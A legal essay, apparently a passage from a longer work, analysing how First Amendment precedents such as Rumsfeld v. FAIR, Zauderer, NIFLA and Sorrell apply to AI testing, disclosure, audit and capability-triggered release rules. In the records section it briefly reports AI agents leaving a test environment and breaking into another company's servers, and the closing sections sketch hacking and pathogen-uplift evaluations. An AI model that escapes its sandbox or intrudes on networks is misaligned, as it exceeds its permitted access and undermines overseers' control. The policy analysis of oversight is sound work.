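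Newman's distinction between programs and recipes is also hard to apply when a model writes for people. One click can make a model produce instructions for growing a pathogen, just as one click could unlock a film, but the model produces only text, and the harm still depends on a reader acting on it. *Vartuli* would help the government only if users followed the instructions mechanically, as Recurrence's customers were supposed to, and difficult laboratory work requires thought.

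## Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006) and duties to test, admit evaluators and report

Giving outside evaluators access before release is conduct, but reporting their findings is speech, so a developer could use the reporting requirement to challenge the whole testing duty. In response, the government would rely mainly on Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), a case about law schools and military recruiters.

### The recruiters on campus

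Many American law schools refused to help employers who would not hire gay people. The armed forces excluded anyone openly gay, so some schools turned military recruiters away or gave them less help than they gave law firms. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, under which a university lost certain federal funds if any part of it, such as its law school, gave military recruiters less access than it gave other employers. The Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights (FAIR), an association of law schools and faculties, sued and won in the appeals court.

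The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Chief Justice Roberts held that Congress could have ordered the schools to admit the recruiters, so it could also make admission a condition of funding. Because his reasoning did not rely on the schools' freedom to give up the money, the case is more useful for AI rules, which mostly take the form of orders.

Roberts wrote that the law governed what the schools had to do and left them free to say what they liked. They could denounce the military's policy, post signs next to the interview room and help students organise protests without losing their funding.

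The schools replied that the law did compel them to speak, since a career office that emailed students about a law firm's visit had to email them about the Army's visit too. Roberts accepted that the First Amendment covers compelled statements of fact as well as opinion. But a notice that a recruiter will be in a certain room at 11 a.m. is nothing like the compulsory flag salute that the Court struck down in 1943. The emails were incidental to the required access, and a school had to send them only if it did the same for other employers. Roberts compared the requirement to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which still regulates hiring even though it forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

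The schools also objected to hosting a message they disliked. In 1995 the Court had let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to carry. Roberts distinguished that case because the organisers expressed a message through their choice of marchers, whereas a law school arranges interviews to help its students find jobs. He added that students could understand that the school did not endorse every employer it let in.

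The schools also argued that keeping recruiters off campus was expressive conduct. Roberts answered that someone who saw the Army interviewing elsewhere could not tell whether the school disapproved of the military, had run out of rooms, or had no part in choosing the location. The school would have to explain its message. If such an explanation were enough, he reasoned, anyone could turn conduct into speech by talking about it. A person could refuse to pay income tax, for example, and announce that it was a protest. He added that the law would pass the O'Brien test even if the conduct were expressive, because equal access helped the military recruit.

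The schools' last claim concerned freedom of association. The Court had ruled in 2000 that the Boy Scouts could not be forced to accept a gay scoutmaster, because his membership would affect the group's message. But the recruiters came to campus as outsiders for a limited purpose and did not become members of the school.

### Running tests and admitting testers

A legislature could require a developer to test whether its model can break into computer networks, much as a car-safety law can require crash tests. That duty alone would require the developer to do some work and learn some facts, but not to tell anyone about them. The developer might object that the law compels a conversation, because evaluators test a language model by writing to it and reading its replies. But the Solomon Amendment was a law about access, even though job interviews consist almost entirely of talk. A testing requirement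 also would not restrict what a developer says to anyone, whereas Kaley Chiles won her case this year because Colorado restricted what she could say to her clients.

The answer could depend on what the test measures. If a state required developers to measure whether their models lean left or right, a court would suspect that the state wanted to correct the lean, and the interest behind the law would concern ideas. A requirement to test hacking ability wouldn't raise that suspicion.

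Admitting outside evaluators is the part of the duty that most resembles *FAIR*. Evaluators, like recruiters, come in for a limited purpose, and the company can publicly criticize their methods. A developer also could not easily claim that turning them away was expressive, because an outsider would not know whether the company was protesting against regulation, protecting trade secrets or short of staff. The association argument also fails, as long as the evaluators only examine the model. It would be much stronger if the law gave an official a seat on the committee that decides how the model should discuss politics.

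The comparison is imperfect because the Solomon Amendment required only *equal* access. A school that helped no employers recruit did not have to help the Army, while the testing duty applies even to a developer that shows its unreleased models to nobody. Roberts relied on equality mainly to explain why the emails were a small imposition, so a stricter access rule would probably still regulate conduct. A cautious legislature could still follow the Solomon Amendment more closely. Developers often give selected customers early access to a model, and the law could require them to give accredited evaluators the same access at the same time.

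A requirement to test before release is harder to defend under *FAIR*. The case supports a duty to admit evaluators, but the Solomon Amendment did not make schools postpone a publication until the recruiters had finished. If releasing a model is speech, a testing duty that delays release needs a separate justification. A fixed testing period, say 30 days, would be much easier to justify than a rule that lets evaluators take as long as they like.

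### Warnings, notices and opinions

A duty to report test results is harder to fit within *FAIR*. The emails that law schools sent for Army recruiters only helped students find an interview. A report on a dangerous model is often the main purpose of the tests, so a court is less likely to call it incidental to the regulation of conduct.

Businesses have long had to publish facts about what they sell, and *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) explains why many such duties are valid. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients among women injured by a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs, and Ohio disciplined him partly for that omission. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline, reasoning that customers benefit from accurate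 information and that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding it. Under the Court's test, which is close to rational-basis review, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The test has been harder for the government to meet since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. The Supreme Court ruled against both requirements 5–4. Justice Thomas wrote that *Zauderer* did not cover the licensed clinics' notice because it described the state's services rather than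 the clinics' own and concerned abortion, a controversial subject. The unlicensed centres' notice was too burdensome even under *Zauderer*. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. But Thomas said he was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

Lower courts disagree about what counts as controversial. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how the Ninth Circuit in 2019 upheld a city's warning about mobile phone radiation because it did not make shops take sides in a political fight. Courts later rejected warnings that acrylamide and glyphosate cause cancer because scientists disagreed about the risk. Claims about catastrophic risk from AI are at least as disputed as claims about glyphosate.

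The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is the most troubling precedent for a duty to report on danger. A 2022 California law required online businesses to report on the risks of a new feature before offering it to children, including whether it could expose them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce those risks. The panel held that the requirement made companies give their opinion on a contested question and enlisted them to censor other people's speech. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. California pointed out that the reports were confidential and went only to the state, but the panel said the First Amendment still applied.

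The rest of the law went back to the trial judge, who blocked it again in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). California appealed. That dispute is less relevant to the testing duty because, according to the California Attorney General's reply brief in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), it depended on how the law defines the businesses it covers.

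The Ninth Circuit also blocked California's reporting law for social media in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), less than three weeks after its ruling on children's safety. The law required companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The judges thought a company's existing rules might be commercial speech, but they objected to making a company explain its views on categories the state had chosen.

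### California's training-data law

The leading test of these principles for AI is a dispute between California and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* sets out, the summary must cover at least twelve topics:

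1. who owns the datasets or where they came from;
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose;
3. roughly how many data points they contain;
4. what types of data points these are;
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
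9. how the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why;
10. when the data was collected;
11. when the developer first used it; and
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated for the purpose.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. (It brought a separate suit against Colorado's AI law the following April, as Simpson (2026) notes in *xAI v. Bonta*.) In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argued that AB 2013 takes trade secrets without compensation, is too vague and compels speech. On the speech claim they asked for strict scrutiny, relying on *NIFLA* and *X Corp.* to argue that a law is content-based if it dictates what a company must disclose. They cited the Boston parade case for the point that the First Amendment also protects a refusal to state facts. They called the law viewpoint-based as well. It exempts systems built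 for certain purposes, such as network security, aircraft operations and national security, and a legislative analysis had mentioned exposing biased data. xAI inferred that California wanted to change what models say by putting pressure on what goes into them.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He first held that the summaries were probably commercial speech. They don't propose a sale, but they give people facts that could help them choose between models. A hospital, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Bernal found nothing in the statute meant to steer a model's output, and he traced the passage about bias to a labour federation that supported the bill.

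He then had to choose between *Zauderer* and a stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. *Central Hudson* is a form of intermediate scrutiny. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. (He wrote that xAI favoured *Zauderer*, which is hard to square with its motion.)

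Under that test, the judge thought it implausible that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. But evidence might still show that they help very little, or that California demanded more than it needed. A preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of winning, and xAI had shown only "a distinct possibility." Its vagueness claim also failed at this stage, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. The judge found the trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

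xAI appealed. Its opening brief, filed in May, called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Its lawyers say that commercial speech means speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and that *Zauderer* applies only to misleading advertisements. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that California wants something like rational-basis review. The state's July brief defends "an important governmental interest" in informing the public, as Weld (2026) reports in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a filing from a free-speech centre at Columbia University, also supports a relaxed standard for accurate information about products.

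Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil-society groups, compares the summaries to a list of ingredients. The brief points out that the Ninth Circuit already held, in the 2019 phone case, that *Zauderer* applies even when a disclosure isn't meant to prevent deception, which makes Bernal's choice of test look too strict. It also points out that xAI's complaint that it has no economic reason to publish the summaries would apply to almost every mandatory disclosure, since a cigarette company has no economic reason to print a health warning.

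xAI has a better argument about the topics that ask for reasons. A developer can count its data points without giving an opinion, but explaining how a dataset serves the system's purpose requires some judgment. The nonprofit replies that nobody disputes why developers clean data or what their products are for. That is probably true of most answers, and a company can keep its answer bland. A court that disagreed could block those two topics and leave the other ten.

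The appeals judges heard argument on 18 November and seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had not ruled by 28 November, so AB 2013 remains in force (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*, a statement from an organisation that supports California in the case, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are complying.

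If xAI wins on a narrow ground, such as trade secrets, other transparency laws would be largely unaffected. A ruling that strict scrutiny applies to every compelled disclosure would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and many laws unrelated to AI. Even then, *FAIR* would support the parts of the testing duty that only require a developer to run tests and admit evaluators.

### Records and incident reports

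A duty to keep test records makes a company write things down, as tax law does to every business, and that is speech in a literal sense. But the records exist so that someone can check what the company did, so they are incidental to the tests, like the emails in *FAIR*. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the panel distinguished the children's-safety reports from a duty to collect and disclose numbers about privacy requests. A log of which tests evaluators ran, on which version of the model and with what result, is similar to those numbers.

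Duties to report incidents to an agency come next in difficulty. If an agent left its test environment and entered another company's server, the law could require the developer to report the time, the systems involved and the steps it took to stop the agent. The Ninth Circuit's *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) supports such a duty. Oregon required drug manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency, which published whatever was not a trade secret, and the court treated the reports as commercial speech. xAI tries to distinguish *Stolfi* on the ground that those manufacturers reported to the government, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public. A developer that adopted this argument would weaken its case against reporting incidents to an agency.

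But *Stolfi* concerned drugs on the market, and many AI incidents involve models that nobody can buy. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Bernal called AB 2013's summaries commercial because customers could use them to compare products, and that reasoning does not obviously cover a model that is never released. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that the law is uncertain where a disclosure has little connection to economic activity.

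A recent climate ruling offers the government a way around this problem. In *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the power they buy. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the court treated these figures as commercial speech because they could affect transactions in the companies' securities. Investors have at least as much reason to care whether a developer's agents have broken into someone else's network than they do to care about emissions. The government could also argue that requiring incident reports is part of regulating the tests themselves, and that commercial-speech law therefore doesn't apply.

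### Publishing a risk assessment

The same climate ruling suggests that laws requiring published risk assessments may also be vulnerable. The judges blocked both the requirement to report emissions from a company's supply chain and a separate law that made companies publish their climate-related financial risks and the measures they had taken to reduce them. *How 9th Circ. Applied 1st Amendment To Climate Disclosures* (Israel and Nielsen, 2026) also reports that the court thought both requirements likely to violate the First Amendment. A law that made developers publish their models' catastrophic risks and their plans to reduce them would have almost the same structure.

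California's loss on climate risk, which has nothing to do with censorship, weakens one argument for distinguishing AI rules from *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The government can still argue with some force that *Bonta* was about censorship, since the harm came from what children might read, while a cyberattack by a software agent has nothing to do with reading. SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose information about their risk assessments, so it is open to the same challenge.

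Suppose outside evaluators give a model 200 chances to break into a simulated network and it succeeds 58 times. A law could require the developer to report any of the following statements.

| Required statement | Nearest precedent | Likely treatment in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators tested the model from 3 to 14 May. | The recruiting notices in *FAIR* | Incidental to regulated conduct |
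| The model broke in on 58 of 200 attempts. | Training-data summaries and emissions from a company's own operations | Commercial speech if the model is for sale, under *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| Releasing the model would probably cause two more serious hospital attacks a year. | Climate-related financial risk | Likely unconstitutional |
| The model's risk to the public is unacceptable. | The children's-safety reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Strict scrutiny, and probably unconstitutional |

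In the second row, the law's purpose is to obtain the information itself, so the duty is no longer conduct with incidental speech. A state can still require that statement because it is a fact about a product. The serious problems begin in the third row, where the developer has to predict how strangers will behave. In the fourth, it must also decide how much danger society should accept. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

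xAI has made the second row easier to defend. Its motion contends that reports from developers or "outside certifiers" who test a model are far more useful to consumers than information about training data. It was arguing against AB 2013, but a state could quote the passage in defence of the testing duty.

Asking developers only for facts has two drawbacks. The figure of 58 in 200 means little to most readers, who want to know whether the model is dangerous, and a developer might choose easy tests to produce a reassuring number. The government can address these problems by interpreting the results itself and specifying the test. In *NIFLA*, Thomas noted that California could have run its own information campaign instead of making clinics deliver the message. An agency could likewise receive the raw results and publish its own assessment, and the developer would remain free to disagree.

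### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, starting in 2028, of how developers follow their safety plans. This requirement is closer to the one in *FAIR* than a duty to publish a risk assessment is, because the developer has to let the auditor in and hand over documents, as the law schools had to let the recruiters in. The auditor forms the judgment, and the developer does not have to endorse it.

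The audit also avoids some of the controversy in *NetChoice v. Bonta* because the auditor checks the company against its own commitments. For example, if a developer has promised to isolate agents during hacking tests and to log everyone who opens the weights file, an auditor can check whether it did so without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. A requirement to publish the auditor's report would still compel some speech, but the developer could publish its own reply alongside the report.

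The plan is easier to challenge than the audit. If a law requires a company to write down which risks it considers catastrophic and how it weighs them, the company can object to the plan on the same grounds as it would to a risk assessment, even if the audit is valid. A plan made up of operational steps, such as when to stop a test and who must approve the use of an external network, requires the company to state much less opinion and gives the auditor something definite to check.

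## Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) and rules triggered by what a model can do

A test result can bring a model under the release rule. If the result records something the model did, the government can say that it is regulating dangerous conduct, but if it records what the model taught somebody, the developer can answer that the government is regulating information. The Supreme Court has twice refused to treat a limit on information as merely a rule on conduct. It did so in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), a case about advice to terrorist groups that the government still won, and in Sorrell, a case about records of doctors' prescriptions.

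### Advice to terrorist groups

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a group that the Secretary of State has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. Material support includes money, weapons and lodging, as well as training and expert advice. Two American citizens and six organisations wanted to help two designated groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, with their peaceful activities. Among other things, they planned to teach PKK members how to settle disputes through international law and how to petition the United Nations.

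In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government defended the ban on material support as a general rule on conduct, like the draft-card law, and asked for the O'Brien test. Chief Justice Roberts refused because, although most material support is not speech, whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said. The statute defines training as teaching a "specific skill" rather than general knowledge, so a lesson on petitioning the United Nations was a crime and a more general talk was not. Roberts compared the case to *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state had prosecuted a man for breach of the peace over an offensive word on his jacket. That law was also a general rule, but the state applied it to Cohen because of his message.

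The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Roberts wrote only that it had to meet "a more demanding standard" than the one in O'Brien; Justia, a legal website, calls this strict scrutiny in its summary. Congress had found that any contribution to such groups helps them commit violence, and Roberts agreed that peaceful aid frees up money for weapons and makes a group look respectable. He deferred to Congress and the executive on these facts, reasoning that national security officials must often rely on informed judgment instead of concrete evidence. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the government had not shown that teaching people to petition the United Nations would promote terrorism.

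A government defending a limit on dangerous biology would quote the passage about evidence, since it can't point to a past epidemic that a model helped to cause. But *Holder* covers only speech addressed to, or coordinated with, groups the speaker knows are terrorist. The plaintiffs could still say anything they liked to everyone else, including praise for the PKK. A developer that releases a model addresses the whole public, and hardly any of its users are terrorists. *Holder* is therefore a much better precedent for a ban on knowingly helping a terrorist group use a model than for a ban on release.

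### Vermont's prescription records

Drug companies send sales representatives, known as detailers, to persuade doctors to prescribe their products. The visits are expensive, so companies mostly use them to promote brand-name drugs still under patent. A detailer sells better if she knows what a doctor prescribes. Pharmacies receive that information whenever they fill a prescription, and many sell it to data miners, firms that analyse it and lease their reports to drug companies.

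Vermont restricted this trade in 2007. Unless the doctor consented, pharmacies and insurers could not sell records that identified the prescriber or allow their use in marketing, and drug companies could not use them for marketing. Exemptions covered health research, insurers' checks on which drugs they would pay for, educational messages to patients and law enforcement. Vermont also funded a programme to teach doctors about cheaper drugs. The legislature found that the goals of drug marketing were "often in conflict with the goals of the state" and that the debate about medicines was frequently one-sided.

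Three data miners and an association of drug manufacturers sued, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Vermont's restrictions by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy held that the law depended on both content and speaker, because researchers could use the records but detailers could not. He also thought, given the legislature's findings, that Vermont was suppressing a viewpoint. The state invoked doctors' privacy, but its law let pharmacies share the records with almost anyone except marketers. It also argued that detailing led doctors to prescribe more expensive and less safe drugs. Kennedy answered that detailing changes prescriptions only if doctors find it persuasive, and that a state can't restrict speech because it is persuasive. The law failed both strict scrutiny and the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, so he did not choose between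 them.

### Beef jerky, train schedules and ink

Vermont tried to avoid both tests by calling its law a commercial regulation. Kennedy accepted that a law aimed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally, and cited Roberts's example of the "White Applicants Only" sign. But he thought the burden Vermont's law put on speech was more than incidental, because the law targeted marketing and the people who did it.

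The state also argued that selling, transferring and using data is conduct. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, had accepted this argument when it upheld a similar New Hampshire law, and had compared prescription data to beef jerky. The Second Circuit had disagreed and compared Vermont's law to a ban on selling cookbooks, laboratory results or train schedules. Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" and that there was a strong argument that prescription records are speech.

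He then declined to decide the point. Even if the records were only a commodity, he reasoned, Vermont's law was like one that prohibits trade magazines from buying or using ink. The Minnesota tax case had established that a special burden on ink, though ink is not speech, can burden the people who print with it. Vermont had denied detailers the records they used for their sales talks, while letting other speakers have them.

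To use the ink comparison, a developer would need to show that a law withholds model weights from some people because of what they would say with them. It would not need to prove that the weights themselves are speech. A state law that let universities but not political campaigns download a model would fit the comparison closely. The release rule is different because it withholds a dangerous model from the whole public, whatever anyone wants to say with it.

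### Breyer's objection

Breyer dissented again, this time with Justices Ginsburg and Kagan. He thought Vermont had passed an ordinary economic regulation that did not forbid or require anyone to say anything. In his view, its only effect on expression was to deprive companies of data that might have improved their sales pitch, and that data existed only because the government regulates prescriptions. He also found no evidence that anyone in Vermont had used the records to argue *against* brand-name drugs, which made the majority's worry about favoured speakers largely theoretical.

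Breyer's broader complaint was that regulators constantly draw the distinctions Kennedy objected to. Drug regulators control what a manufacturer says about drugs but not what a shop says about furniture. A manufacturer may not suggest an unapproved use of its drug to a doctor, while an independent researcher is free to advise against that use. Breyer warned that if each of these rules needed special justification, judges would take over economic policy, as they did in the early twentieth century when they struck down laws regulating business.

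The warning matters for AI because almost any useful safety rule will name particular companies and abilities. But Vermont's law was an unusually poor example to support it, because the legislature had said it wanted to weaken one side of an argument. A rule against releasing hacking agents has no comparable aim.

### Two readings of the decision

On a narrow reading of *Sorrell*, Vermont lost because it disfavoured certain speakers and their message. Kennedy's opinion supports this reading. He wrote that a law that kept the records confidential except in a few well-justified circumstances would have been quite a different case, citing the federal medical-privacy statute as an example. On a broad reading, information is speech, so any rule on collecting, selling or using data is a rule on speech. If that is right, and weights are data, then the release rule must always pass a First Amendment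 test.

The narrow reading fits the text better, because Kennedy decided the case on the assumption that the records were a commodity. Healy (2020), a student note on software, therefore treats the suggestion that data may be speech as dictum, a remark that the decision did not depend on and that later courts may decline to follow. Healy still interprets the facts in a way that would help developers. On this account, the case involved speech with no human listener, because the data miner meant to feed the records to an algorithm. That seems overstated, since the reports went to people, who used them to decide which doctors to visit and what to say.

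Later courts may still follow the broad reading even if it is dictum. In *When Speech Is Not “Speech”*, Bhagwat observes that the Supreme Court appears to define speech to include all information sharing. He warns that this definition puts unsustainable pressure on the law when the Court also insists on strict scrutiny for nearly every content-based rule.

Bambauer (2014), in *Is Data Speech?*, defends the broad reading by arguing that the First Amendment protects a right to create knowledge. She argues that when it is unclear whether an activity counts as speech, a court should therefore ask why the government wants to regulate it. If the reason is that people might learn something, the government has to justify the regulation under the First Amendment. Data privacy laws exist for that reason, so she concludes that data is speech for the purposes of privacy law.

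In notes on a talk by Bambauer, Tushnet (2013, *Santa Clara Internet Law WIP part 4*) records the question of how data on a server can be speech if nobody has looked at it. Part of the answer is that photographs and handwritten notes are also recorded information. In notes on a second discussion of Bambauer's paper, Tushnet (2013, *Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3*) records the objection that treating data as speech would invalidate antitrust law, since companies collude by exchanging information. The reply is that antitrust law forbids the collusion, not the exchange of information.

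The law professor Neil Richards took the narrower view in *Data Privacy, Speech, and the Right to Be Forgotten After Sorrell* (2013), which he adapted from a chapter of his book *Intellectual Privacy*. In the book, he favors strong protection for people who publish true facts but treats most rules on companies' databases as ordinary commercial regulation. He thought Vermont's mistake was to discriminate against marketers, and that courts would be unlikely to strike down a privacy law that treated everyone alike.

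Richards describes existing law more accurately, but Bambauer's question about the government's reasons is more useful for AI. The state may fear a model's weights because of what people will learn from the model or what the model will do when somebody runs it. Her theory protects the developer only against rules based on the first fear. The government fears a hacking agent for what it can be used to do, as with a skeleton key, so a rule against it need not be an attack on knowledge, even for someone who believes that data is speech.

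### Faceprints in Illinois

The dispute reached an AI company in a suit against Clearview AI, a facial-recognition firm. Clearview copies photographs from the internet and turns each face into measurements called a faceprint, so a customer with a picture of a stranger can find other pictures of that person and often a name. By 2021 the company had more than three billion faceprints, according to the ACLU's *Illinois Court Rejects Clearview’s Attempt to Halt Lawsuit Against Privacy-Destroying Surveillance* (2021). Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to notify people and get their consent before capturing a faceprint. Clearview had done neither, so the ACLU and several other groups sued.

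Clearview claimed a First Amendment right to analyse public photographs. Volokh and Bambauer (2020), one of whom had proposed the broad reading, supported the company in *Brief of Amici First Amendment Clinic at Duke Law*, which was a chance to test that reading. According to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in a database of AI litigation, the ACLU answered that the act did not directly regulate speech and would pass intermediate scrutiny in any case.

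Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson let the suit proceed in August 2021. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief against Clearview, quotes her finding that making faceprints "involves expression and its predicates", which have some First Amendment protection. But she held that the act was content-neutral and applied the O'Brien test. She found that Illinois had an important interest in privacy and security, since people whose biometric data has leaked have little recourse. The consent requirement was no greater than necessary, she held, because it gave people control over their data. When Clearview complained that the act would damage its business, she replied that the company had created billions of faceprints without checking whether that was legal everywhere.

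Her finding of neutrality is open to question. The act covers pictures of people but not pictures of cats, and she reasoned that this distinguishes between sources of data, not topics. The Federalist Society's *ACLU v. Clearview AI* doubts that higher courts would agree. In a 2020 case on robocalls, the government argued that an exemption for debt collectors depended on who was calling, but the Supreme Court found that it depended on what the call was about. The comparison seems weak, because the Illinois act applies to a faceprint whatever subject it is used to discuss.

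The essay's complaint about tailoring is stronger. Nothing in a photograph shows that a person lives in Illinois, so a careful company might have to stop collecting faces from anywhere. Meyerson left Clearview to solve that problem. A developer subject to the release rule has an easier task because it can test its own model.

EFF reports that a federal judge in Chicago hearing many similar suits against Clearview also applied intermediate scrutiny and found the act narrowly tailored. The state case settled in May 2022, and DAIL notes that the settlement bars Clearview from offering its database to most businesses. Neither ruling binds courts outside Illinois.

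EFF agreed that intermediate scrutiny was right, but because Clearview's purposes were purely commercial and its faceprints did not concern any public issue. A state could not say the same of a language model that millions of people use to discuss politics, so it would do better to rely on Meyerson's reasoning, which gives an AI company's data processing some protection but still allows a neutral rule to limit it.

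### A model that breaks into a network

Suppose a law forbids releasing a model if, in at least 10 of 200 attempts, it opens a file without permission or human help. To test a model, evaluators build a copy of a company's network, put the file on a server, and connect the model to a program that runs its commands. The model writes a command, the program runs it, and the server responds. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. If the model opens the file, the server's log shows when and from which account.

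On the narrow reading, *Sorrell* is no obstacle to this trigger, because it favours no message and would apply to any developer's model. On the broad reading, the weights are information and releasing them is speech. Even then, the rule is content-neutral and faces intermediate scrutiny, because the trigger does not depend on what the model or its developer communicates to anyone.

A developer might object that the model acts by writing text commands, and cite *Holder*, where Roberts rejected the O'Brien test because the conduct that triggered the law "consists of communicating a message". But Roberts was describing people who teach other people, and a command to a server doesn't inform or persuade anyone. Similarly, a law against using stolen passwords does not restrict speech, even though a thief uses a password by typing it.

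A more serious difficulty is that the rule is triggered by what the model can do but prohibits something the developer does. If publishing weights is speech, a trigger based on conduct doesn't make it conduct. The trigger can only keep the rule neutral, and the government would still have to pass intermediate scrutiny, as it did against Eric Corley.

The number of attempts also needs care. If a model has a 2 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

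1 − 0.98^n

which is about 18 percent for 10 attempts and 98 percent for 200. If the law asked only whether anyone had shown the model able to break in, the answer would depend on how long the evaluators kept trying. An official could continue testing a disfavoured company's model until it got through, and stop early with a favoured one. A legislature can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts, the tools and the pass rate in advance.

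A model might never touch the server but write an excellent report on the network's weaknesses, which a human attacker could then exploit. Security firms lawfully sell such reports every day. A test that scored the report would measure information. To stay neutral, the trigger therefore has to count only intrusions and leave the report out, even though some attackers would find it just as useful.

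### A model that explains how to make a pathogen

For biology, suppose evaluators recruit 200 volunteers with no laboratory training and ask them to complete harmless procedures that resemble steps in making a pathogen. All of them may use the internet, but only half may also use the model. If 12 of the 100 without the model succeed and 30 of the 100 with it do, the model has raised the success rate by 18 percentage points, and the law forbids its release because the increase is above 10 points.

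The government could argue that this test is as objective as a server log, because it counts completed experiments and nobody has to grade the model's prose. But Vermont could have produced an equally objective number by counting the extra brand-name prescriptions that doctors wrote after a detailer's visit. Both figures measure what happens when somebody receives information, understands it and acts on it. The volunteers who used the model did better because it taught them something, and in *Holder*, teaching a "specific skill" brought the plaintiffs under the ban on material support.

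Vaguer wording would not solve the problem. A legislature could forbid the release of any model that materially raises the risk of an epidemic, without mentioning advice or instructions. But the breach-of-the-peace law in Cohen v. California was also worded generally, and the Court still looked at why the state had applied it to Cohen. If a model only writes text, a regulator's only reason for applying the epidemic law to it would be what the text explains.

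The narrow reading of *Sorrell* gives the government a little more room to regulate. A trigger that covers instructions for making a pathogen doesn't favour the state's side of a public debate, because the instructions don't take a side. Vermont also feared that doctors would make lawful choices it disliked, whereas an attack with a pathogen is a crime. These differences reduce the suspicion that officials are censoring an opinion, but they do not make the trigger content-neutral.

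The trigger may also appear to single out speakers. If a textbook or a university course can lawfully teach the same steps, a developer will argue that the state lets everyone except AI companies share the information, much as Vermont let pharmacies share records with everyone except marketers. The government would need evidence that a model gives help that a textbook does not, such as working out why a particular experiment failed. The volunteer study provides some evidence of this, because the comparison group already had the internet.

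So on either reading, the pathogen trigger would probably face strict scrutiny or the similar standard Roberts applied in *Holder*. Preventing an epidemic is as compelling as any government interest, and a court might defer to officials' judgment about the risk. It would defer much less on whether a ban was necessary, especially if the developer could have removed the dangerous knowledge or limited it to vetted biologists.

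### A trigger set by compute

A compute trigger, such as 10^26 operations, is content-neutral on both readings of *Sorrell*, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose developers want to release 20 models. Eight took more than 10^26 operations to train, and three of those can break into the test network. The other twelve took less, and two of those can break in. A ban on releasing models above that threshold would stop five harmless models and miss two of the five dangerous ones. An accurate intrusion test would stop only the five dangerous models.

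| Trigger | What the evaluator records | Content-neutral? | Fit with the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | A count of arithmetic | Yes | Poor |
| The model enters a network without permission | A server log | Yes | Good for attacks by the model, but misses advice to human attackers |
| The model explains how to make a pathogen | How much people learned | No | Good |

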